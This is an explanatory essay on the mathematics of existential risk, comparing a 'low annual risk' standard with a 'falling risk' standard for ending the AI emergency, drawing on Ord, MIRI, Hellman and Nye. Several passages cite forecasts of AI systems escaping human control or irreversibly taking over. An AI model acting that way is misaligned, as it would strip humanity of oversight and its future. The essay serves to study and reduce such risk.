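# Two Standards for the End of Existential AI Risk: A Low Annual Risk or One That Keeps Falling

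## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and the two standards

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity, and they regard the years of its development as an emergency. Anyone planning for that emergency needs a way to tell when it is over. There are two main standards. The first is that the yearly probability of such a catastrophe has become low. The second also requires that the probability will keep falling towards zero, because even a tiny yearly risk, if it never shrinks, adds up to near-certain catastrophe over a long enough time.

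A world can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a treaty on AI held the existential risk at one in ten thousand a year but could not lower it further. The emergency would be over if the standard is a low annual risk, but if the risk must keep falling, the emergency would continue and might last for thousands of years.

### Definitions

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an inescapable dystopia. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as excerpted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), defines it slightly more narrowly, as extinction or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare. A comfortable world that had permanently given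 up almost all its potential would count as a catastrophe under Ord's definition but probably not under theirs. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys the rival definitions, including whether to speak of lost potential or lost expected value. The choice matters for AI because some of the feared outcomes leave people alive but permanently powerless. It matters less for the arithmetic, which only requires that the event be permanent and able to happen only once.

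The *hazard rate* is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The unit must be stated because 1 percent a month is a far higher risk than 1 percent a century, and the literature uses both figures. Ord starts a worked example from 1 percent a century. The monthly figure comes from the policy debate of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with proposals for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The option it considers ideal is a legal ceiling on risk, with outside assessors checking that each company incurs, for example, less than 1 percent existential risk a month. The group concedes that this is an enormous figure. US aviation rules, by comparison,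 allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

*Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over a period, or the area under the curve when the hazard rate is plotted against time. *Total risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens during the period, which is one minus the probability of survival. The two are almost equal when they are small, but cumulative risk grows faster and can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

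### From a yearly risk to the chance of survival

To survive three years, humanity has to survive the first, then the second, then the third, so the yearly chances of survival multiply:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year given survival through the first, and so on. If the risks over three years are 2 percent, 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the chance of surviving all three is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.9653, and the total risk is about 3.47 percent. Adding the yearly risks gives 3.5 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts second- and third-year catastrophes in worlds that had already ended.

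If the hazard rate changes continuously, one can cut the period into shorter and shorter steps, and the product then settles on an exponential:

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds

In this formula, h(s) is the hazard rate at time s, H(t) is the cumulative risk up to time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this form, and so does the economist Gan (2026) in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models an AI company whose systems might escape human control. Gan gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month lasting a year. The cumulative risk is then 0.12, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 0.99 and subtracting the result from 1 gives almost the same total risk, 11.4 percent.

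The formula can also convert a total risk into a cumulative risk. The AI Futures Project assumes, for illustration, a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover during an eighteen-month sprint from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan converts this into a cumulative risk of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. Spread evenly over the eighteen months, that is about 0.077 a month, nearly eight times the example ceiling for a single company. The same group supposes that regulation could reduce the 75 percent to 40, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.51. Three companies running at 1 percent a month each would reach that in about seventeen months, so a ceiling on the rate limits total risk only if the time is also limited.

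For small hazard rates, multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives a close estimate of the risk over a century. A constant rate of 0.01 percent a year gives a total risk of 0.995 percent over 100 years, or about 1 percent. For larger rates, the estimate is much too high. A rate of 1 percent a year gives a total risk of 63 percent over a century, rather than 100 percent.

Under a constant hazard rate, the chance of survival halves over a fixed period, the half-life, just as the amount of a radioactive isotope does. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents that fail partway through long tasks. If the risk is 0.01 percent a year, the half-life of civilization is about 6,900 years. The period with an 80 percent chance of survival is only 0.322 of the half-life, or about 2,200 years. Over 100,000 years, roughly a third of the time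 that *Homo sapiens* has existed, the chance of survival is about 1 in 22,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, over an unlimited future, humanity has a chance of surviving only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. A constant rate, however low, fails this condition because the area keeps growing without limit. Humanity avoids certain catastrophe only if, roughly, "the world is on track eventually to grow ever safer". The result assumes a future without an end date and covers only human-caused catastrophes, but it is still the main mathematical reason for wanting more than a low rate.

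### Where the standards come from

The "time of perils", the best-known phrase for a dangerous period that a civilization might survive, comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that might be familiar on many worlds, in which life arises, then intelligence, then a science powerful enough to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations learn to restrict how they use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest, less lucky or less prudent, die out.

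Sagan thought humanity had entered such a period, a few centuries long, and supported the claim with a list of dates. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but no one understood the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s, and researchers discovered the damage to the ozone layer in 1974. The list doesn't include AI, but Sagan inferred from the dates that other dangers of our own making, some perhaps more serious, were probably still undiscovered. This makes it hard to declare the perils over. An observer in 1950 who added up the known dangers of nuclear war would have left out its effect on the climate, and a low estimate of risk today might also leave out something important.

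Sagan thought that even the survivors would face some danger, because impacts from space threaten every planetary society in the long run, and that every surviving civilization therefore has to become spacefaring. Later writers turned his phrase into the *time of perils* hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend a version of this hypothesis, and they agree with the philosopher David Thorstad, who has modelled its consequences, that others have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

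The term *acute risk period* has a different origin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, used it in a fundraising post in December 2017. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted, in which humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and then brings it about. Nobody can yet say much with confidence about that future, and anyone who rushes to lock in an answer is likely to make catastrophic mistakes. MIRI therefore placed a stable period before the decision, to give people time to improve their judgment and solve the full problem of alignment, which is making fully autonomous AI pursue the right goals.

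In MIRI's sequence, the acute risk period had to end first, followed by a stable period for deliberation, and only then by irreversible decisions about the long-term future. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, carries a significant chance of existential catastrophe over the next few decades, everyone concerned has to act under time pressure. MIRI expected such decisions to go catastrophically badly under those conditions.

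MIRI also expected some risk-reducing technology to end the acute period, with a deliberately limited AGI system doing much of the scientific and engineering work. Some readers took this for MIRI's own plan, but *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. The favoured means later changed. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the leading answer is worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to enhance human intelligence, or to find some other way past humanity's "window of fragility". The argument about time pressure still applies because it never depended on the means of relieving that pressure.

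The 2017 sequence doesn't specify what hazard rate would count as low, how long the stable period would last, or what must happen to the risk after the deliberation is finished.

Others have since used MIRI's term more strictly. A short wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk, defines the acute risk period as the time in which it is *possible* to destroy all of civilization. On this definition, the period lasts until humanity is technologically and civilizationally mature and has spread across the stars, so that no single act could destroy everyone. Taken literally, this means that a world where destruction was possible but extraordinarily unlikely would still be in its acute risk period, even if its people had all the time they needed to think.

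Ord uses *existential security* to mean a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that total risk over the whole future is small. The EA Forum's *Existential security* describes two stages for reaching it. Humanity first reduces the most pressing risks, which Ord calls preserving its potential. It then virtually eliminates all future risks, which he calls protecting its potential. The *long reflection* follows, when humanity works out what to do with the future it has secured.

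This resembles MIRI's sequence of safety first, then thought, then the large decisions, but the schemes differ in how much safety has to come first. MIRI needed enough to relieve the time pressure so that people could think well. Ord wants eventual failure to be nearly impossible, because for him the whole of the future is at stake, and a civilization that deliberated wisely for a few centuries and then destroyed itself would have lost nearly all of it. The schemes also differ in scope. MIRI built its argument around AGI, while existential security covers every source of existential risk, so a world that had dealt with AI but still faced a serious danger from engineered pandemics would not have reached it.

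These purposes depend on the area under the hazard curve over different periods. A constant risk of 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 1 percent over a century, which is the total that matters to someone who needs a century of calm. Over millions of years the same rate makes catastrophe practically certain, so it is too high for someone who wants humanity to last that long.

### The two standards

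Let h(t) be the hazard rate per year and L the level that counts as low. On the *safe-state standard*, the acute risk period is over at time T if h(T) has fallen to L or below, whatever the rate does afterwards. The *falling-risk standard* also requires h(t) to be on course to approach zero as t increases beyond T. The fall need not be smooth, so this standard can still be met if the rate rises for a decade, as long as the long-term trend is downward.

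The word "dropped" means that a low rate before the danger arrives does not count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report for the judgment that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Someone who accepted that judgment and concluded that the hazard rate from AI was low for the moment would still have no grounds for calling the acute risk period over, because the systems they were worried about would be still to come.

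Any world that meets the falling-risk standard also meets the safe-state standard, but not the reverse. Even the stricter falling-risk standard is not quite equivalent to existential security. A low enough flat rate can keep total risk small if the future has a definite end. If the future has no end, a rate can fall towards zero so slowly that its sum over time still grows without limit.

The two standards also call for different evidence. The safe-state standard requires an estimate of the current hazard rate and a comparison with the past, which is already hard for an event that has never happened. The falling-risk standard also requires a forecast about institutions and technologies that may not exist yet, and that forecast has to stay accurate for as long as one wants humanity to survive.

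Both leave L unspecified. Either one percent a century or one in a million a year could count as "low", and a sensible choice between them depends on how long the rate has to last.

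## How low is low enough for a fixed length of time

To put a number on L, the yearly rate that counts as low, one has to choose a time span and the total risk one will accept over it. If the hazard rate stays at L for N years, the chance of survival is e^(−LN). Setting this equal to 1 − R, where R is the acceptable total risk, gives the highest constant rate allowed:

L = −ln(1 − R) / N

Take a total risk of 10 percent over a century. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105, and dividing 0.105 by 100 gives 0.00105 a year, or about 1 in 950. Other choices give these yearly limits:

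| How long the rate must last | 1 percent total risk | 10 percent total risk | 50 percent total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 4,975 | 1 in 475 | 1 in 72 |
| 100 years | 1 in 9,950 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 144 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 99,500 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 995,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 99.5 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.44 million |
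| 1 billion years | 1 in 99.5 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 1.44 billion |

The tolerable rate depends far more on the time span than on the total risk accepted. Accepting a 50 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 1 percent raises the tolerable rate by a factor of 69, but planning for a billion years instead of a century lowers it by a factor of ten million.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives an extreme case. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years, the hazard rate must be below about 1.8 in a million per century (the paper's figure, 1.6 in a million, is slightly too low). Raising that chance to 90 percent requires a rate only 175 times lower, so almost all the difficulty comes from the length of the period.

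One can also start from a proposed rate and work out how long it would be good enough. The Stern Review, a British government report of 2006 on the economics of climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1 percent a year, as a reason to give future benefits less weight. Stuart Russell, an author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a much lower figure. In testimony that PC Gamer reported, Russell said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is closer to 1 in 100 million a year. The chances of survival at these rates, and at one in between, are:

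| Constant yearly risk | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90.5 percent | 36.8 percent | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.99 percent | 99.9 percent | 99.0 percent | 36.8 percent | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999 percent | 99.999 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.0 percent | 1 in 22,000 |

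*Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that at the Stern Review's rate, humanity would have a 99.3 percent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years. Russell's rate would be safe enough for almost any human plan, but humanity would have the same tiny chance of surviving a billion years at that rate as it would of surviving 10,000 years at the Stern Review's rate.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives a far stricter limit from three duties to later generations, which concern fairness, humanity's unfinished business and keeping options open. Under each duty, the acceptable risk is at most 10⁻²⁰. If that is a yearly rate, the total risk would take about ten billion billion years to reach 10 percent.

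The 10 percent in these examples is only an illustration, and it is a high risk to accept even for those who care only about people alive today. With eight billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of 1 in 950 amounts to about 8.4 million expected deaths a year.

### The nuclear precedent

People argued over the same arithmetic during the Cold War. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) recalls that in 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". If certainty means a 99 percent chance, Snow's claim implies a constant risk of about 37 percent a year. The decade passed without a nuclear war. In 1984 the campaigner Helen Caldicott used the same phrase about the build-up of weapons, but she gave no deadline.

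In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the Stanford electrical engineer Martin Hellman offered a proof that any fixed yearly chance of global war, however small, makes it certain in the long run. He divided history into two states, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could return from global war to armed defence, as it did in 1918 and 1945. Hellman assumed that a nuclear world war would end civilization, which makes global war an *absorbing state*, one that the world can enter but never leave. Russian roulette works the same way. A player with a one-in-six chance of dying each turn has a 97.4 percent chance of dying within 20 turns. With more chambers in the gun, the player would probably last longer but would still eventually die.

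A risk that falls fast enough can have a small total, so Hellman overstated his case when he also wrote that it makes no difference whether the probability varies with time. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Nye cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin in which a 1 percent risk that shrinks by a fifth every year adds up to only 5 percent over all time. Hellman's proof does hold for any risk that stays above some fixed level, however low.

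In a later chapter, in *Nuclear War*, Hellman claims that over a much shorter period, small daily chances "taken together over a century" make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". The mathematics alone can't establish this. A 99 percent chance of war within a century requires a yearly risk of about 4.5 percent, and the chapter gives no yearly estimate. It gives examples of how a war might start, such as the 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even".

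In the same chapter, Hellman argues that freezing the arsenals would help, but war would still be inevitable. Cutting them from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would not change that. Neither would eliminating every existing weapon, because people would still know how to build new ones and would be under tremendous pressure to do so in wartime. To prevent the war, in Hellman's view, countries have to stop threatening force and fighting small wars, and give up the "mentality of war" behind both.

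This amounts to rejecting the safe-state standard, and the rejection depends on the time span. Suppose that halving the arsenals also halved a yearly risk of 1 percent. The half-life would double from 69 years to 138, and war would still come eventually. But the chance of avoiding war for the next century would rise from 37 percent to 61 percent. Someone who needed a peaceful century would have good reason to want a treaty that halved the arsenals, even if it didn't change how people think about war.

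Hellman's own solution doesn't require the risk to fall gradually. The 1985 model has a third state, a world beyond war, which is also absorbing because its people have given up war for good. Hellman doesn't calculate the odds of reaching it, but they follow from the model. If each year has a probability p of global war and q of moving permanently beyond war, the chance that war comes first is p / (p + q), so people can survive a constant yearly risk if q is high enough relative to p. With p at 1 percent and q at 4 percent, the total risk over all time is 20 percent, even though the yearly risk stays at 1 percent for as long as the danger lasts.

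Nye, who ran US nonproliferation policy under President Carter, objects to the assumption that the risk is constant. In the inevitability argument as he presents it, a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99 percent after 8,000 years. (The correct figure is about 87 percent, and 99 percent takes about 18,000 years.) Nye compares human affairs to loaded dice rather than independent coin flips, because one throw can change the odds on the next. War was less likely in 1963 because the high risk of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders into being more careful. Nye concedes that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, but he considers such wars rare and thinks one might stay limited and prompt people to reduce the danger of a larger war.

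Dependence between years doesn't by itself invalidate the calculation, because each p in the survival formula is already the risk given everything that has happened so far. If leaders learn from a crisis, the later values of p are lower. The result depends on whether they stay lower, and Nye's example shows only one drop after one crisis. Risk can also rise, and Nye himself lists new dangers, including Russian nuclear threats and the problems that AI and cyberattacks create for the command of nuclear forces. Leaders could learn from 1962 because nothing irreversible had happened. Nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, so any learning has to come from near misses and smaller accidents.

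Nye's reply therefore shows that disaster is not certain, but it does not show that we are safe. He claims only that the right choices could "in principle" bring the probability close to zero.

### A risk budget for the whole future

Ord sets the limit for humanity's whole future. In *The Precipice*, he calculates that if humanity reduced existential risk to 1 percent a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. He calls a future unsustainable if its accumulated risk climbs towards 100 percent. He argues that humanity should instead set a strict *risk budget* for its whole future and treat it as a "non-renewable resource", with each generation using as little as it can.

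Cumulative risk is the natural unit for such a budget because, unlike total risk, it adds exactly across periods. A budget of 10 percent total risk is 0.105 in cumulative risk. If the development of advanced AI used up a total risk of 5 percent, or 0.051, about 0.054 would remain. The highest flat rate for the next 10,000 years would then fall from 1 in 95,000 a year to 1 in 185,000. A total risk of 10 percent or more during development would leave nothing. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical 40 percent chance of takeover under regulation is 0.51 in cumulative risk, nearly five times the whole budget.

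A budget of this kind works only if later generations keep to the original budget. People who have lived through a century with a 10 percent risk no longer face that risk, and they might think it reasonable to allow themselves another 10 percent for the next century. If this happened every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 35 percent. Thorstad calls reducing existential risk a difficult problem of coordination between generations, and it is especially difficult here because the people who set the budget can't enforce it after they die.

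Nye, by contrast, thinks the living owe later generations roughly equal access to important values such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. He rejects adding up the interests of centuries of unknown people. A low, flat hazard rate fits the duty Nye describes well because each generation faces the same danger as the one before. But under a flat rate, the later a generation would live, the less likely it is to exist, so the rate fits Ord's budget badly.

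### The case for the safe-state standard

A defender of the safe-state standard can share Ord's concern for the whole future and still argue that a constant, low annual risk might be enough, since the future may have a physical end. Ord mentions the death of the last stars and the decay of all matter as possible limits. Michael Aird, a researcher who has written about Ord's concept of existential security, imagines the end coming in a trillion years. If humanity reduced the risk to 1 in 100 trillion a year and kept it there, the total risk over that time would be about 1 percent.

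Aird's example is mathematically sound but doesn't help much in practice. His rate is a million times lower than the one Russell thought people would accept, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish it from a rate a thousand times higher.

A better argument is that nobody has to secure the whole future at once. In MIRI's sequence, the annual risk has to stay low only until people have finished deliberating. If that takes 50 years and the acceptable total risk is 10 percent, the limit is 1 in 475 a year. If it takes 200 years, the limit is about 1 in 1,900 a year. These limits are demanding, but far less strict than 1 in 100 trillion.

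The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar goal, which he calls *viatopia*, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome. MacAskill prefers this to aiming at a particular ideal future because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. That ignorance is also a reason not to require a plan for the next million years before declaring an emergency over.

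People today also have little control over distant risks. Thorstad argues that they may be able to reduce the risk in this century and nearby ones, but probably can't cut the risk a million centuries from now by many orders of magnitude. Nye points out that conditions are more likely to change over longer periods. People may therefore never be able to show that they have met a standard that depends on risk in the distant future, and those who insisted on such a standard might keep emergency restrictions on AI in place long after the restrictions were no longer needed.

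### Who chooses the span, and what happens afterwards

The weak point in this case is the length of the deliberation, for which EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects several proposals. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)", a research agenda by Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill perhaps a million. If the total risk can be at most 10 percent, the annual risk can be at most 1 in 950 over one century and 1 in 9.5 million over a million years. Two people could agree on the purpose of the stable period and on the current annual risk, and still disagree by a factor of ten thousand about how low that risk has to be.

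Longer periods raise a further problem. Critics of the long reflection, including Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, argue that virtually eliminating existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions about issues like global governance and space colonization, which people were supposed to postpone until they had thought about them. This objection is weaker for a short period with a modest limit, which may not require such drastic measures. A million-year period requires a far lower annual risk, and humanity might have to decide much of its future to reach it.

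Being free to choose the span also gives people a way to cheat. A government or an AI company that wants to declare the emergency over can shorten the span until the present rate is low enough. A total risk of 10 percent over ten years allows a rate of 1 in 95 a year. If they chose a new ten-year span each decade and the rate stayed the same, the chance of surviving a century would be only 35 percent. Fixing the span and the acceptable risk before anyone sees the estimates would make this harder, although developers would still have an incentive to underestimate the risk.

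A risk low enough for a fixed period still accumulates if it continues after the period ends. If the rate is still 1 in 950 a year after a century of deliberation, the next century carries another 10 percent risk. Over 44 centuries at that rate, the chance of survival falls below 1 percent. The safe-state standard is therefore adequate only if something during the stable period ends or greatly reduces the risk.

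In Hellman's three-state model, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how long the deliberation takes. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 in 950 a year and the deliberation has a 1 percent chance each year of leading to a permanently safe condition, so that it takes a century on average. The chance that catastrophe comes first is about 9.5 percent. If the deliberation takes a thousand years on average, the chance is 51 percent, and if it never leads to safety, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

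Someone using the safe-state standard for a fixed period therefore has to explain what will replace the flat rate and roughly when. They could leave the details to later generations, as MIRI and MacAskill do, but would still rely on a prediction that the risk will eventually fall.

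## How fast risk must fall if there is no end date

If there is no end date, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for the risks of all future years to add up to a finite number. If the sum grows without limit, catastrophe will come eventually, even if every year is safer than the last.

### The condition and its proof

The result follows from the survival formula, S(t) = e^(−H(t)). A hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative risk H(t) never falls. If it levels off at a finite value H∞, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−H∞), which is greater than zero. If it grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. Medical statisticians use the same formula. In a model described in *Analysis of survival data with cure fraction and variable selection*, e^(−H∞) is the cure rate, the share of patients who will never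 have the event under study, such as a relapse.

If each century has its own risk, p₁, p₂ and so on, all below 1, the chance of surviving n centuries is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), because 1 − p is at most e^(−p) for any risk p. If the sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then after some century M, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is at most the sum of their chances, so people who survived century M would have a better than even chance of surviving every later century. The chance of surviving through century M is also above zero, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Multiplying the two gives a positive chance of surviving indefinitely.

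A rate that falls but levels off above zero therefore eventually leads to catastrophe. The EA Forum comment *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* discusses a model in which the risk settles at 1 in 10,000 per period after a time of perils. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³. Freezing technology has the same problem if the frozen world still carries some risk. In the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, every level of technology has a hazard rate above zero, so permanent stagnation makes long-term survival impossible.

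The average risk also falls in Hellman's three-state model, even though people there face a constant yearly risk of war until they move permanently beyond it. With a 1 percent chance of war each year and a 4 percent chance of escape, most worlds that survive 50 years have already escaped, and the average hazard rate among the survivors is only about 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard levels off at 0.223, which corresponds to an 80 percent chance of survival. *survextrap*, a paper on extrapolating patients' survival, likewise explains that a group in which only some patients are cured can have the same survival curve as a group in which everyone's hazard falls gradually to zero.

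### Schedules that pass and fail

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives an example of a risk that falls fast enough. It starts at 1 percent a century and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. These risks add up to 10 percent, and Ord calculates that humanity would have a 90.46 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The survival formula gives the other figures in this table, which compares his schedule with five alternatives:

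| Risk in each century | Sum of the risks | Survival after 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, shrinking by a tenth each century | 10 percent | 93.7 percent | 90.5 percent | 90.5 percent | 90.5 percent |
| 1 percent, halving each century | 2 percent | 98.0 percent | 98.0 percent | 98.0 percent | 98.0 percent |
| 1 percent divided by the square of the century's number | 1.6 percent | 98.5 percent | 98.4 percent | 98.4 percent | 98.4 percent |
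| 1 percent, shrinking by a tenth each century to a floor of 0.01 percent | no limit | 93.7 percent | 33.5 percent | practically zero | zero |
| 1 percent divided by the century's number | no limit | 97.1 percent | 90.7 percent | 79.0 percent | zero |
| 20 percent, shrinking by a tenth each century | 200 percent | 24.5 percent | 12.0 percent | 12.0 percent | 12.0 percent |

Risk can fall towards zero too slowly to keep the sum of the risks finite. If each century's risk is 1 percent divided by the century's number, the risks are 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.33 percent, 0.25 percent and so on. The third and fourth centuries together add more than 0.5 percent, as do the next four centuries and the eight after those. Each doubling of the time adds at least another 0.5 percent, so the sum grows without limit.

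Dividing by the square of the century's number is enough to make the sum finite. In general, if the hazard rate is proportional to 1/t^α, cumulative risk is finite when α is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) derive this threshold in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, which asks whether a person or a body of information could last for ever by copying itself. They also show that there is no slowest schedule that works, since any successful schedule can be slowed a little more without making the chance of survival zero. But slowing it lowers that chance. If each risk in Ord's example lasted ten centuries instead of one, the chance of surviving for ever would drop from 90 percent to 37 percent.

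*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a harsher case, exactly on the threshold. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last longer still. In one version, something that has lasted for a time t₀ has a t₀/t chance of lasting to time t, so it has a one in three chance of reaching three times its present age. Its hazard rate at time t is then 1/t, which falls forever. Its median remaining lifetime always equals its current age and so keeps growing, but it is still certain to end.

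The hazard rate can also fall towards zero while dangers grow, if safety improves faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to (1 + t)^k while other changes lower it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². The hazard rate falls towards zero whether k is 0.5 or 1.5, but cumulative risk is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. The direction of the trend is therefore not enough to tell whether cumulative risk is finite.

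### Cumulative risk and the trend

A schedule can pass this test and still give humanity poor odds. If the risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by a tenth each century, humanity has a 41 percent chance of surviving the first five centuries and a 12 percent chance of surviving for ever. The schedule that sets each century's risk at 1 percent divided by the century's number fails the test but leaves a 79 percent chance of surviving a trillion years. Each time the span grows tenfold, the chance of survival falls by only about 2.3 percent of its previous value, so it takes about 7 × 10³¹ years to reach 50 percent. For the first 1.26 million years, humanity would be more likely to survive under this schedule than under Ord's.

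Cumulative risk therefore matters more than the direction of the trend. The falling-risk standard excludes the first few centuries of the 20 percent schedule because it also requires the current rate to be low. If "low" meant 1 percent a century, the emergency would last 29 centuries, and humanity would have a 13 percent chance of surviving it. The future would then be fairly safe, as the standard implies, but humanity would already have faced most of the risk.

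A ceiling on the rate cannot replace a limit on cumulative risk either. In Gan's main scenario, an AI industry that stayed at the monthly ceiling for all 30 months allowed would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a policy of doing safety research first would stay under the same ceiling with a risk of 8 percent or less.

Anders Sandberg points out in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that reducing the rate early helps more than reducing it by the same amount later, because people benefit for longer. If people left the risk at 1 percent per century for ten centuries before starting Ord's reductions, the chance of surviving for ever would be 82 percent instead of 90 percent.

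A falling estimate of risk can also be misleading, because the true risk may not be falling. Suppose the true hazard rate is constant but unknown, and any value from zero to 1 percent a year is equally likely. The initial estimate is 0.5 percent. After a thousand years without a catastrophe, the high values are much less plausible, and the estimate has fallen to about 0.1 percent. Ord shows that an estimate of this kind eventually falls as 1/t. It falls because each year of survival is further evidence that the constant rate was probably low from the start.

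### Temporary rises

A temporary rise in the hazard rate adds a finite amount to cumulative risk, so it can't make a finite total infinite. Adding a danger with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to Ord's schedule would lower the chance of surviving forever from 90.5 percent to 85.9 percent. This would be a serious loss, but humanity could still have a long future.

Rises in risk can even recur for ever if they shrink quickly enough. But crises that stay equally dangerous will eventually destroy humanity, however rare they become. Suppose a crisis with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe came in the first century, the tenth, the hundredth and so on. Nearly every century would be safe, and humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving the 11 crises of the first trillion years. But there would always be another crisis, so its chance of surviving all of them would be zero.

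This makes it risky to judge the long-term trend from a quiet period. A civilization could spend thousands of years improving its everyday safety without getting any better at handling a rare emergency.

### Whether constant effort is enough

Ord thinks continually reducing the risk may be easier than it sounds. If the dangers of each century were unrelated to those of the next, people would have to put in more and more effort to keep lowering the risk. But some work lowers the risk in many centuries at once, such as studying existential risk, building institutions and making civilization more prudent and patient. The stock of new man-made dangers may also be limited, for example because technology reaches a ceiling. A constant effort could then keep the risk falling.

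Gan's model of an AI company shows how the first reason could work. A month of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard in every later month by 8.3 percent, so steady research makes the hazard fall as it does in Ord's example, but much faster. In one version, Gan assumes that after AI overtakes the top human experts, some danger remains, capabilities stop rising, and safety research continues. The cumulative hazard from then on is about 11.6 times the initial monthly rate. If that rate were 1 percent a month, the total risk over all later time would be about 11 percent.

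Gan derived the 8.3 percent from the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. The calculation also assumes that researchers can keep removing the same share of the remaining risk every month, which they might not manage if returns diminish. If the risk in each century is 1 percent divided by the century's number, it falls by a half in the second century, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth. These cuts are larger than Ord's tenth before the tenth century and smaller after it, and the sum of the risks grows without limit. A civilization that made the easiest improvements first could easily follow a path like this.

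If the number of dangers is limited, that problem doesn't arise, because people can eventually eliminate them all, but how quickly they do so still matters. Suppose there are 100 dangers, each with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any century, and people eliminate one at the end of every century. The risk starts at 1 percent per century and reaches zero after 100 centuries, but humanity has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving that long. If the number of dangers were unlimited, and each century brought a new one with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before anyone could control it, eliminating old dangers could never bring the risk below 0.01 percent per century, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

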